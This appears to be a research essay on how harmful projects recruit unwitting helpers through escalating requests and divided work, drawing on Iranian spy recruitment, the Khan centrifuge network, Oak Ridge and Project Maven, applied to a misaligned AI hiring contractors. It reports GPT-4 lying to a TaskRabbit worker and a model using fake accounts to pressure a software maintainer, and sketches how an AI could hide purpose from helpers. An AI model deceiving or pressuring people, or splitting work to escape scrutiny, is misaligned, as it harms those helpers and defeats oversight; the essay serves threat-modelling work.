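The number of cases has risen quickly. In February 2026, Israeli police counted about 40 such indictments since October 2023, involving some 70 people. By July there were indictments in more than 60 cases, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Rabbis emerge as key voices warning Israelis about Iranian spy recruitment*. *You Heard About Them When They Were Arrested* (Shalev, 2026), on the Israeli news site Mako, put the number of Israelis arrested on suspicion of working for Iran at close to 100 in two years. Prosecutors had by then filed 197 indictments since October 2023 for spying or acting for any enemy, not only Iran. By late October 2026, courts had sentenced only eight of Iran's recruits, most of whom had faced the lesser charge of contact with a foreign agent, so much of what is known about the others is still allegation.

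Graffiti was a common first task. *Spies among us* (Crissy, 2025), a review of 35 cases, describes an Israeli soldier who came across an Iranian handler while looking for work online. According to investigators, he began by spraying slogans in Tel Aviv and later filmed the air-defence system he served on, including highly classified material. He received a total of $2,500. A 13-year-old boy also sprayed graffiti for money, but never carried out his handler's request to photograph the same kind of system.

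Two young men from Tiberias went further in about six weeks. All Israel News' *Over the past two years, Tehran tried to build a spy ring* reports that in May 2025 a handler posing as an Israeli left-winger asked them to write messages criticising the government and film themselves burning the messages. The handler then paid each of them 1,000 shekels, nearly $300, to film shopping malls and hospitals. Finally, the pair were promised $60,000 to kill a scientist and reportedly agreed to go abroad to train for it. Police arrested them on 15 June.

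The pair's combined reward rose about a hundredfold between the second stage and the third. The low-ball experiments suggest that big jumps tend to fail, but there the requester made the favour more demanding without offering anything extra. The Tiberias offer is more like the rising rewards in Welsh's cheating experiment, except that the act also became far worse.

*Spy Versus Spy*, a paper from the Washington Institute, a US think tank, documents 39 Iranian plots in Israel between 2013 and 2025, 31 of which involved Israeli citizens. Recruits had sprayed graffiti, lit fires and gathered information, but at the time of the count, none of the plots had led to a successful assassination or targeted attack.

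Israeli authorities think the handlers were too impatient. Israel often gives its own agents in Iran assignments over months or years, whereas Iranian handlers moved quickly from graffiti and photographs to attacks. In some murder plots, planning began only nine days after recruitment. Most recruits balked at the most serious tasks, which fits the experiments in which people resisted a large increase in what they were asked to do, and Chartrand's finding that a second request can backfire if it comes too soon.

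But the explanation is hard to test, because nobody has compared fast and slow handling of similar recruits. Refusal was also not the only reason the plots failed. Israeli authorities told the Washington Institute that they stopped several plots that were very close to being carried out. Within weeks, the Tiberias pair seem to have accepted a huge increase in what they were asked to do. Haste may have driven away many of Iran's recruits but still left a few who were willing to go on, and a handler who recruits thousands of people might accept that.

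### When recruits began to suspect

Two accounts seem to disagree about whether Iran's recruits knew who they were working for. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) reports that the newspaper Haaretz investigated a group of at least 70 detainees and found most of them "clueless". They believed they had answered genuine job offers, and even after several tasks did not realise that they might be helping someone who threatened Israel. One had bought and photographed a packet of cigarettes, and another had filmed a hotel lobby. The Washington Institute, however, found that in 25 of its 31 cases the Israeli recruits knew or at least suspected that they were working for Iran. Many told themselves that their tasks fell short of real spying.

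Timing may explain part of the difference. The Washington Institute's figure does not show when the suspicion began, and a recruit could easily have been ignorant during the first task and suspicious by the fifth. All Israel News reports that recruits often had no idea at first but soon understood as the work turned into recognisable espionage. The two men from Tiberias knew whom they were working for by the time they were filming malls and hospitals, before anyone mentioned an assassination. Prosecutors argued that Stern became suspicious early and grew more so while he deepened the contact.

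The two accounts also cover different periods, and the Washington Institute counted cases, some with several recruits, while Haaretz looked at individuals. The disagreement about how many recruits ever understood is probably real, and the public evidence does not settle it.

An older case is often given as an example of people who kept helping someone they suspected was an Iranian operative. *Four Israeli Women Arrested For Providing Intelligence To Iran* reports that the Shin Bet announced charges against four women in January 2022. A man calling himself Rambod Namdar had contacted them on Facebook, posing as a Jew living in Iran, and some stayed in touch with him for years. The Shin Bet said the women suspected he was an Iranian operative but still sent him photographs and information for money. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that this claim applied to only some of the women.

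The prosecution largely failed. One woman was acquitted first, which The Jerusalem Post's *Court acquits Israeli woman of being an Iranian spy* calls rare. In 2023 the same court acquitted a man and another woman and convicted a third woman of a lesser offence, according to JNS's *Two more Persian Israelis acquitted in Iran spying case*. But The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis acquitted in Iranian spy case* says that ruling cleared two women and a man of passing information. The Shin Bet's announcement is weak evidence that the women suspected something, though the acquittals do not prove that they suspected nothing.

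A newer case shows in more detail how recruits react when they become suspicious. On 6 December 2026, prosecutors indicted five Israelis in their late teens and early twenties, one of them a serving soldier. The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* sets out the allegations, which no court has yet tested. The work began when an acquaintance in Ukraine offered one of them a plausible job watching people suspected of theft or of cheating on their partners. He and his girlfriend then filmed a residential building where a security researcher lived, for $400, and were promised another $3,000 if they found the researcher.

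Some members of the group refused particular tasks. The couple would not photograph a surveillance balloon once they learned it was at a military base. Another member at first refused to photograph an airport and told two of the others that the request was clearly Iranian espionage. One of them allegedly replied that they should ask for more money. Prosecutors say the group stayed in contact with the handler.

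The soldier asked a woman he knew to film a stretch of coast because the handler was unhappy with the first recording. She recognised the place as a military base and refused. She had not done any earlier jobs for the handler, while the man who made the first recording was already part of the group. Her refusal is what we would expect if earlier tasks make people more willing, though she may just have been more cautious than he was.

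Some newer recruits need no persuading. Amir told the Jerusalem District Court that after an earlier recruit's ten-year sentence became known, more Israelis reported suspicious approaches to the police, but more also contacted Iranian handlers themselves to ask for paid work. In May 2026 thousands of Israelis received text messages that openly offered payment for intelligence and directed them to an Iranian embassy or an online operative. Shalom Ben-Hanan, a former Shin Bet official, thinks Iran may consider such a campaign successful if it recruits one or two people out of thousands. These offers have continued despite public warning campaigns, and anyone who accepts one knows from the start that the client is Iran.

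### Who is missing from the evidence

The authorities identified nearly all the recruits in these cases. Someone who sprayed two slogans, collected the money and stopped replying is much less likely to appear in an indictment than someone who went on to follow a scientist. Small tasks therefore probably lead to serious ones less often than the known cases suggest. The cases also leave out people who refused the first request, so nobody can calculate a success rate like those in the laboratory experiments.

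Successful recruits may also be missing from the known cases. According to the Moscow Times article, a focus on "disposable" agents draws attention away from recruits who have moved on unnoticed to more complex work. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but they rarely identify the perpetrators. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its latest update, 29 had happened before the second half of 2025 and came to light only later, so any count for a recent period is likely to grow.

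Arrest also cuts some recruits' involvement short. Some people in Schuurman's dataset with one known operation might have taken on a second if the police had not stopped them, and others might have carried out a second that nobody has discovered. In Israel, a group of recruits of Azerbaijani descent spied on military sites for about two years. The authorities noticed them only when they began watching a senior military figure whom their handlers had told them to kill. Since a more serious task can lead to an arrest, the last task in an indictment may not be the last one the recruit would have accepted.

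Both sides in a trial also have reasons to slant the evidence about what recruits knew. Defendants benefit from claiming ignorance. Stern denied having the state of mind that the offence required, and after his conviction his lawyer sought a lighter sentence, arguing that he had shut his eyes without being fully aware. Shortly after his indictment, a student who knew him said in Ynet's *Israeli charged with working for Iran is Vizhnitz Hasid* that he was surely not trying to do anything wrong. Security services and prosecutors have the opposite incentive, and the acquittals in the Namdar case show that courts do not always accept their account.

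Messages the recruits wrote at the time are better evidence than what either side says later, because the recruits did not yet have a defence to prepare. Stern told his handler he was worried about going to prison, and the remark about Iranian espionage comes from an exchange within the group. Prosecutors selected both messages for their indictments, so they may not be typical of what recruits write. They do show that, in these two cases at least, someone realised before the arrests that the work could be criminal.

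## How dividing the work hides its purpose

Many of the Russian and Iranian recruits could tell from the task itself that something was wrong. Dividing the work hides its purpose only if no helper can tell this from their own task. A task looks harmless when it has ordinary uses, a cover story explains it, and the helper cannot see the other parts of the work.

In the example of the idle servers, proofreading a business letter needs almost no explanation, because people pay for that every day. Collecting post from a rented mailbox for an unknown firm is a little stranger, so the contractor may ask what the firm does. More unusual tasks need more convincing cover stories. Even a convincing story might fail if the contractors could talk to each other, because together they could probably work out that the firm existed only on paper.

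Some cover stories also explain why the helper can't be told more. A contractor who asks about the purpose and gets no answer has a reason to worry. But a contractor who is told that the client's plans are confidential may stop asking, because honest businesses keep secrets too.

### The Malaysian centrifuge factory

All of this happened at Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a factory near Kuala Lumpur that made centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear programme in 2002 and 2003. These centrifuges enrich uranium. The order came from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

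The fullest account is a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). According to it, B. S. A. Tahir, a businessman close to Khan, offered SCOPE what looked like a legitimate order for the petroleum and gas industry. SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff and normally machined parts for cars and oil companies. It made 14 types of component, worth about 13 million ringgit (roughly $3.4 million at the time), and shipped them in four consignments to Dubai, where the staff believed the customer was. The aluminium they used was not subject to export controls, so buying it raised no concerns.

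Tahir also placed a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, in the factory. Tinner took back his drawings whenever the staff finished a component, and reportedly said he was protecting trade secrets. According to the police, the staff suspected nothing.

When the police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysia's nuclear regulator and its nuclear research institute, specialists there could not confirm that the parts came from a centrifuge. The regulator wrote that they could fit many industrial or household devices, and that nobody could assign them a definite use without seeing a significant portion of the assembly. The machinists had the actual parts and, for a while, the drawings, but they had no training in nuclear technology and no reason to think of it.

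Fox News' *Police: Khan Sold Iran Nuke Equipment for $3M* reports that the police concluded only Tahir and Tinner knew the true purpose. This conclusion was convenient for some powerful people. The biggest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company was an investment firm owned by the Malaysian prime minister's son, and Tahir had been a director of that firm. SCOPE's managers also had an interest in looking innocent. The Taipei Times (2004) reports that they let journalists into the factory to show that any contribution had been unwitting. Its reporter heard the oil-and-gas story from the workers.

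Someone else at SCOPE may have known more than the police said. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) names a second person affiliated with the company who, with Tinner, was in charge of buying the aluminium. But buying uncontrolled metal does not show that he knew its purpose. It is easier to believe that the machinists did not know, because the regulator's specialists could not identify the parts either.

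Knowledge varied more widely in the rest of the network. The police believed that some suppliers, mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, realised that their components could be for centrifuges. Others had no idea, because what they sold resembled equipment for oil drilling or water treatment. One project can therefore have unwitting, suspicious and knowing helpers, even when they all do similar work.

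### Steps that are hard to divide

SCOPE's components could not make a complete centrifuge on their own. Somebody in Libya would have had to combine them with parts from elsewhere, and would have known what they were building. Assembly undoes the concealment because it lets one person see the pieces together. Assembling them in stages only delays this, since each stage reveals more than the last.

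This is less of an obstacle when the fragments are information, because the AI can combine them by itself, which it could not do with machine parts. In the example of the idle servers, it can combine the business name, the mailbox and the logo into a customer record, so no person has to see them together.

The final act is also hard to disguise, because the harm is usually visible. A person can carry a parcel without knowing what is inside, but someone setting fire to a warehouse will usually realise they are doing harm. Exceptions occur when the harmful part is invisible. The two women who smeared a nerve agent on Kim Jong-nam, the North Korean leader's half-brother, said they had thought it was a prank.

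Some steps need judgement about the goal. A machinist can check a part against a drawing without knowing what the part does. But if the drawing contains a mistake, or a supplier offers a slightly different metal, someone who knows what the part is for has to decide whether it will still work. The Khan network had Tinner at the factory for about 18 months, which suggests it needed at least one person there who understood the job.

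A requester can try to write instructions for every foreseeable decision, but someone who knows the purpose still has to make the unforeseen ones. This is true of any project with many small parts, so dividing the work rarely removes the need for people who know its purpose, though it can reduce their number to very few. If the Malaysian police were right, two such people were enough to keep a factory of 30 working on the project.

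### The courier in Kamianets-Podilskyi

Some parts of a violent project can reveal much more than others, as a bombing in western Ukraine on 5 February 2025 shows. Ukraine's domestic security service, the SSU, says that two recruits acted separately under one Russian handler. Both had joined through a Telegram channel that offered easy money. A 17-year-old student made a bomb and left it in a hiding place. The other recruit collected it, with instructions to deliver it as a parcel to an army recruitment office in Kamianets-Podilskyi.

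The second recruit realised that the handler might want him dead because he was a witness, so he hired a delivery courier to take the parcel instead. The bomb was detonated remotely when the courier reached the office, killing him and injuring eight people.

The student built the bomb, so he could not have been unwitting. The second recruit evidently knew or suspected enough to fear for his life. Only the courier was an unwitting helper. Delivering strangers' parcels was his ordinary job, so he had no reason to be suspicious. Neither the handler nor the original plan had included him.

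The suspicious helper protected himself by giving a piece of the work to someone who knew less than he did. He did not refuse or go to the police, and the attack went ahead. A requester may therefore benefit from unwitting helpers it never recruited and may not even know about.

The SSU is a wartime security service, and no court had yet tried the suspects it described. New Lines Magazine's *Russia's New Weapon* gives a slightly different account, in which four people were injured, and does not mention that the dead man was a hired courier.

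New Lines also describes two later attacks in Ukraine whose carriers knew different amounts about what they were carrying. In Mykolaiv, on 14 February, a woman believed she was delivering a large amount of money. Her bag contained a bomb that a group of teenagers had built, and the explosion killed her and three soldiers. In Ivano-Frankivsk the following month, two teenagers were carrying a bomb they had made when it went off, killing one of them. Both knew it was a bomb, but not that their handlers would detonate it before they had put it down.

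The Ivano-Frankivsk handlers needed to hide only the fact that would have made the teenagers refuse, not the whole purpose. Similarly, if a helper would probably object to only one part of a project, an AI might tell them a good deal about the rest.

### Ignorance and reduced responsibility

Dividing work can also make people more willing to take part in something they know is harmful, as with the prison guard in Bandura's example. This willingness is easy to confuse with ignorance of the harm, because both let a project continue that someone might otherwise have stopped.

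*The Perils of Obedience* describes a version of Milgram's experiment in which participants only read out word pairs while another person pressed the switches that appeared to shock the learner. Of 40 participants, 37 continued to the highest shock level, compared with 25 of 40 when participants pressed the switches themselves. Ignorance can't explain the difference, because the participants who only read the word pairs knew that the learner was apparently being shocked. They told Milgram that the man at the switch was responsible.

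The participant may also have been influenced by having an obedient companion, the accomplice who kept giving the shocks. In another of Milgram's conditions, two accomplices pressed the participant to continue but left the switches to him, and 29 of 40 participants gave the maximum shock. Company alone therefore seems to explain only part of the rise from 25 to 37. Haslam and colleagues found that an indirect role raised obedience independently of the other factors they examined. However, the role was indirect only in the condition where 37 obeyed, so their finding rests on the same 40 people.

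Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann (1974) made a more direct comparison in Australia. They split the teacher's job between a "transmitter", who passed on the order to give a shock, and an "executant", who carried it out. In each pair, one was a real participant and the other an accomplice.

| Experiment | Participant's role | Went to the highest shock |
|---|---|---|
| Milgram | Gives the shocks | 63% |
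| Milgram | Reads the words while someone else gives the shocks | 93% |
| Kilham and Mann | Passes on the orders | 54% |
| Kilham and Mann | Gives the shocks | 28% |

Transmitters were almost twice as likely as executants to continue to the end, although both knew what the shocks were supposed to do. In his review of the obedience experiments, Blass (1999) reports that 40% of the 25 male executants and 16% of the 25 female executants obeyed. The overall rate of 28% is the lowest he found in any standard version of the experiment, and the highest was 91%. Because the rates vary so much, comparing Kilham and Mann's percentages with Milgram's reveals little, and it is more informative to compare the two roles within their own study.

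Their results also suggest a limit on what a requester gains by adding intermediaries. If both people in a chain were real participants, and each obeyed at these rates independently of the other, the order would be carried out only about 15% of the time. The experiment did not test such a chain, and a willing transmitter might well influence the executant. Still, the last person in the chain can refuse even if everyone else is willing. In Kamianets-Podilskyi that person was the courier, who had no reason to refuse because he did not know what he was delivering.

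Recent studies have looked for the same effect in the brain. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) let participants order a mildly painful electric shock to another person for a little money. In some rounds the participants decided for themselves, and in others they relayed the experimenter's order. Someone else or a robot then pressed the button, and the participants could see the victim's hand twitch on a screen. Activity in brain regions associated with empathy was equally low whether participants had made the decision or only relayed an order, and it was higher in people who delivered the shock themselves.

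That comparison is limited because the people who delivered shocks came from an earlier experiment with a matching design, and only 23 participants contributed brain scans to the new one. A weaker response in these regions also does not prove that someone will agree to do more harm. But the victim's pain was equally visible to everyone, so the result fits the idea that acting through another person weakens the reaction to that pain.

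The effect may not be specific to harm. *Only giving orders?* reports that people who gave orders had a reduced sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an outcome, whether or not the outcome was harmful. If so, the effect is more than an excuse people make after doing something wrong. An administrator who asks a colleague to change a setting might feel less responsible for the change even if it does no harm.

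Giving people a larger role might make them less obedient. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran a shortened version of Milgram's experiment that ended at 150 volts. Half of the 80 participants first taught the learner the material, while the others only tested him. Nine of the 40 who had taught him refused to finish, compared with four of the 40 who had not. That difference could easily be chance, but the experimenter also had to urge those who had taught him more often to continue, a statistically significant difference.

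Grzyb and Dolinski also question how completely people hand over responsibility. When Milgram later asked his participants to divide the blame, those who had obeyed to the end assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. They may have felt differently while giving the shocks, since they had had time to reflect before he asked.

Telling helpers what their work is for may not stop them if they feel less responsible for the result. It might have stopped SCOPE's machinists at once, because they didn't know what they were making. But the participants who read out the questions in Milgram's experiment could hear the learner's protests, and 37 of 40 carried on.

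### Oak Ridge and Project Maven

The largest example of people working without knowing what their work was for comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Oak Ridge, a secret city in Tennessee with a wartime population of about 75,000, produced the enriched uranium. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that senior people there knew they were separating uranium but not how powerful the bomb was or exactly how it worked, and that the people below them did not know what they were working on at all.

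One man spent three years watching a dial and turning a valve each time the needle reached the end. A woman in the laundry held clean uniforms up to an instrument and sent back any that made it click. She was checking for radioactive contamination, but did not learn this until after the atomic bomb had been used. Her task seemed odd to her, but that did not matter much because wartime secrecy could explain almost anything.

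Unlike SCOPE's machinists, these workers knew that they were doing secret war work for the United States, and they had taken the job on those terms. Many might have agreed to help build the bomb if the Army had asked them. Oak Ridge therefore shows that a huge workforce can remain ignorant of a project's purpose for years, but not that these people would have refused if they had known. The Army also had fences, guards and the trust that many people place in their government during a war, all of which a requester hiring strangers online lacks.

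Even so, the workers noticed things that did not fit. Two tall chimneys never gave off smoke, because they were air intakes. Freight trains arrived full and left empty. One supervisor remembered a worker who had watched the chimneys for two months, decided that something funny was going on and said he was leaving. According to one rumour, Oak Ridge was a model socialist community planned by Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's wife. Without the key fact, workers often guessed wrong about what was going on, and some concluded that the work was a waste of time.

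The crowdworkers on Project Maven knew much less about their requester. Maven was a Pentagon programme to develop software to identify objects in drone footage, and Google was a contractor. In February 2019, The Intercept reported that Google had used crowdworkers hired through Figure Eight, a data-labelling company, to label images for the project. The workers were paid very little and did not know they were contributing to a military programme.

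Image labelling can easily hide its purpose from workers, even when nobody intends to deceive them. Marking the buildings or vehicles in a picture could help train a self-driving car or improve a map, and the worker would do much the same thing in either case. Such jobs are also so common that a labeller has little reason to ask what each one is for.

In 2018, after learning about Maven, thousands of Google's own employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and Google then decided not to renew the contract. The labellers had no chance to make the same objection because they didn't know how their work was being used. Even if they had known, they might not have objected, since Maven was a lawful government programme that some of them may have supported. Google's permanent staff also had more influence over the company and could protest at less risk to their income.

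Maven is the closest of these cases to an AI agent hiring people on a gig platform. The labellers worked remotely on small, separate tasks, through a company rather than directly with the client. The ordinary structure of the work kept them from seeing how it would be used, without the need for the fences and secrecy oaths of Oak Ridge.

### What ignorance costs the requester

Hiding the purpose can make the work slower and more dangerous. Feynman's best-known example is a group at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The Army had selected these young men from across the country for their engineering ability. They ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines, but nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months.

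When Feynman took over the group, he got permission to tell them what they were calculating and why. He says they became excited, worked at night without supervision and invented better methods. The group then finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate.

Feynman says that telling the group what the work was for was all that had to be done, but his account includes other changes. The previous supervisor had been so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped managing anyone. The group had also begun running two or three problems at once. Nobody can tell how much of the ninefold increase came from knowing the purpose.

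Some of the improvements would have been hard to make without that knowledge, or at least without the interest it created. Shortly before the first bomb test, the group had about a month to finish an urgent calculation. They realised, without Feynman's help, that a mistake on one card at first affected only the cards close to it. Instead of starting again, they could correct a small batch and run it quickly through the machines while the main calculation continued.

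Dividing the labour did not itself slow the work. Before the IBM machines arrived, Feynman and his colleagues tested the calculation with a room of women using mechanical calculators. Each woman did one operation, such as cubing a number, and passed the card on. This was much faster than having each person do every step, and it matched the speed predicted for the machines, although the women got tired. A helper can do an unchanging step efficiently without knowing anything else about the work, but that lack of knowledge becomes a problem when something goes wrong or the method needs to improve.

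At Oak Ridge, workers' ignorance of the material they were handling could have killed people. The staff kept getting their measurements of enriched uranium wrong, even with written instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on visiting, although the Army wanted to keep information from moving between the sites. He saw workers wheeling around a large tank of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified. They said yes, because they did not know that too much purified uranium in one place could start a nuclear reaction.

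The Army had considered this danger and thought the plant would never hold enough material. It had not realised that much less is needed when the uranium is in water. One group understood the physics and another knew how the plant stored its uranium. Neither had the other's knowledge, so neither could have found the mistake from its own part of the work.

Los Alamos then sent Feynman to inspect the plant, and he found that the problem was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but had missed the boxes in the room on the other side of the wall. Someone responsible for only one room could have followed a sensible limit and still helped create a dangerous amount.

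An officer asked Feynman to tell the staff only what to do, without explaining how the reaction worked. Feynman replied that they could not follow safety rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless they were fully informed. The colonel in charge agreed. Once the staff had the explanation, they set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

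Feynman told these stories decades later to entertain an audience, and he is usually their hero. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, but not the conversations he describes. Whatever his exact words were, people who do not know what their work is for cannot judge which mistakes matter.

A misaligned AI would face the same problem with its contractors. Suppose the proofreader in the idle-servers example corrects an unusual spelling in the company's name. The letter no longer matches the name that another contractor registered, so the booking system rejects the customer. The proofreader could not have known that the spelling mattered. The AI could prevent this by telling her to leave the name alone, but only if it had foreseen the mistake, and each such instruction reveals a little more about what the letter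 is for.

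## When the requester is an AI system

The requesters in these cases were people, or organisations run by people. AI systems have also hired workers, lied to one and pressured a programmer, mostly in situations that people had set up for them. There seems to be no published case of an AI system escalating its requests to one person or dividing a harmful project among strangers on its own initiative. Any estimate of whether one could do so rests on these smaller episodes and on how much easier AI makes each strategy.

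### The TaskRabbit worker

In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. GPT-4 messaged a worker on the gig platform TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors. The worker asked, half jokingly, whether it was a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle. According to an account that Joseph Cox quoted in Vice, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

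The Alignment Research Center's own record shows that the researchers made many of the decisions in this episode in advance, though people often retell it as the story of an AI that decided to trick someone. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs because it could not process images or sound. It needed an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for customers, but opening one meant solving a CAPTCHA. The researchers then told it to hire a human to open the account and share the login, and they supplied a TaskRabbit account for the purpose. They also provided a debit card with $250 on it, according to the commentary *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*.

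The researchers therefore chose the goal, the use of a person and the platform. GPT-4's own contribution seems to have been the false excuse, which suggests that even an early model would deceive a worker when the truth might lead the worker to refuse. The lie concealed who the client was, but the worker could see what the task was. The Russian recruits also did not know who was paying them, but in the GPT-4 case nothing harmful depended on the result.

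The episode is also dated. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models from 2025 on a common type of CAPTCHA. The best model solved 56% of the simplest puzzles, but none solved more than 2% of the hardest. An AI system today has less need to hire someone to solve CAPTCHAs and more reason to hire people for tasks that software cannot do at all.

### An AI that hires shop staff

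By 2026, AI systems were hiring people with much less direction. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, gave an AI agent called Luna a shop to run, $100,000, a credit card and the instruction to make a profit. Moneywise reports that Luna wrote the job advertisements, held interviews with the camera off and hired two people. According to Fortune (2026), another of the company's agents advertised a barista job at a café, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, all without a person making the decisions.

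People still oversee these agents and sign contracts on their behalf. Andon Labs signed the shop's lease, its staff approve significant purchases, and it formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay. The jobs are ordinary and lawful. Even so, Luna hired the two workers without telling them that it was an AI, according to the small news site Claw Times. An applicant may therefore not know that an AI is assigning the work, even when the work is legitimate.

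### What was for sale on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, the gig platform open to AI agents, has no employer like Andon Labs between the agent and the worker. Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 public listings from it on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after it opened. Requesters had posted 99 of them through software channels, which let a program create a listing without anyone using the website.

A software channel does not prove that an autonomous AI was responsible, because a person can write a short script that posts listings or tell an agent exactly what to post. Mehta and Deshkumar found further signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds, and some listings gave workers an address for their results that works only on the requester's own computer. But a script written by a person would leave the same signs, and Mehta and Deshkumar accept that they cannot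 rule out a human operator. The count could also be too low, because an agent that uses the website through a browser looks like a person.

Workers also had almost no way to tell whether a requester was human. The platform labelled the requester as human on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from software channels.

Human activity has also been wrongly attributed to AI systems. Moltbook, a social network reserved for AI agents, became famous for its bots' conversations and their invented religion, but heise online's *Rent a human* reports that an analysis has refuted the claim that only AI agents post there. In autumn 2026, someone stood in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) explains that the requester was a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, who had paid $70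 through RentAHuman.

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abusive listings they found into six kinds.

| Kind of abuse | Listings | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts for someone else | 8 | $13 |
| Standing in for another person at work or in job interviews | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts | 12 | $10 |
| Following or commenting on social media to order | 5 | $1 |
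| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Signing up to financial sites through referral links | 5 | $4 |

The paper's summary gives $25 per worker as the median price of these services, but that is the median for all the listings, and most of the abusive work was cheaper. The number of abusive listings is also uncertain, because the six kinds add up to 35 but the count in the paper's later test of screening rules is 51.

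Some of the paper's classifications are debatable. One listing that it treats as reconnaissance was a request to bring a cold soft drink to a venue in Barcelona at an exact time. Krook quotes what is evidently the same listing, in which an agent requested the drink for "my human David". The request may have been a joke or a demonstration, and it has no obvious victim.

Most of the clearer cases did not involve compartmentalization. For example, someone told to be discreet while sitting in another person's job interviews can tell that the arrangement is dishonest. The closest case to compartmentalization was a set of seven listings that asked workers to phone a public library and report facts such as its opening hours to a program. Nothing suggests that the purpose was harmful, but if it had been, a worker who made one of those calls could not have known.

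Few of these requesters completed a hire. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places for workers, mostly because some were for hundreds of people to do the same thing, and only about 0.8% of the places were filled. That figure probably understates how much work people did. One of the researchers applied for a listing by following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot, as instructed, and never heard back, so the requester gained a follower without hiring or paying anyone.

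### The platform in late 2026

RentAHuman now has far more workers than jobs. By its own figures, 539,000 people had registered within two weeks of the launch, and its homepage advertised more than 787,000 profiles in early December 2026. Most of the growth had happened by July, when JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) put the figure at 776,000. A reporter tried to earn money there in February and, according to the headline of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), "didn't make a single cent".

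There is much less evidence of demand, and less still from AI agents. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings visible on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531. Of the 779 that described a real task, 676 had a human label and 72 had an agent or bot label. Those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Users declare these labels or the platform assigns them, so they do not prove that an AI acted independently. Two rival sites were almost empty, and in August they had four open listings between them.

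The platform's founder, Alexander Liteplo, likewise told iProfesional that the listings usually come from people who manage or use AI agents. The start-up investor Y Combinator says on its page about the company, *RentAHuman*, that a team of three is collecting data for AI and robotics firms and running experiments such as an AI-managed laundromat.

The tasks with agent labels do look like ones software would need a person to do. YeckehZaare found that 75% of them involved acting in the physical world, compared with 45% of tasks with human labels. But a large share of them were research fieldwork, and 20 names are too few to support a general claim about what agents ask for.

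Some workers will do a task without being told what it is for. A listing in Porto offered €9 to walk in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it. Somebody did it, though the listing gave no reason. The small fee was enough to get this odd errand done without a cover story, perhaps because the platform is known for strange requests.

### Persuading one person

Escalation depends on influencing a single helper, and AI systems can be very good at influencing people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to make real donations.

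The donation results are more relevant here than the debate results, because escalating requests are meant to get someone to act. A person who agrees with an argument may still do nothing, whereas a donor has given up money. But donating is socially approved, like most of the favours in the foot-in-the-door experiments, so a system that is good at raising money for a cause may not be good at getting an administrator to sign a false report.

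In a second study, of 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested slow, hidden influence (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

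The chatbot in the experiment never asked its users to do anything, so the result does not show that gradual influence by AI fails in general, or that escalation would fail. In an escalation, the helper does something at each step, and the explanations for the foot-in-the-door effect, such as self-perception, consistency and habit, all start from the person's own earlier act. The administrator in the idle-servers example can also extend a job by an hour every night without forming any view about how much computing power the AI should have.

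The result weakens one version of the threat, because it suggests that an AI would achieve very little by spending months of friendly conversation trying to soften someone's views before asking for anything. An AI might do better to make one open, well-argued request and lie about the reason for it. That would fit Köbis's finding about sudden opportunities, though neither study tested such a request.

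### The fake accounts

In July 2026 an AI system pressured a real person who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published by the institute, describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who looks after the code. The institute says that no harm resulted.

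Like the administrator, the maintainer had authority over something the AI was trying to change. The model made one requester look like several, rather than building up to its request through smaller ones or dividing the work among people. In Milgram's experiments, having two accomplices urge the participant on made little difference to obedience. But a maintainer who hears the same complaint from several apparent users may be easier to sway, because the complaints seem to be independent evidence that the change is needed.

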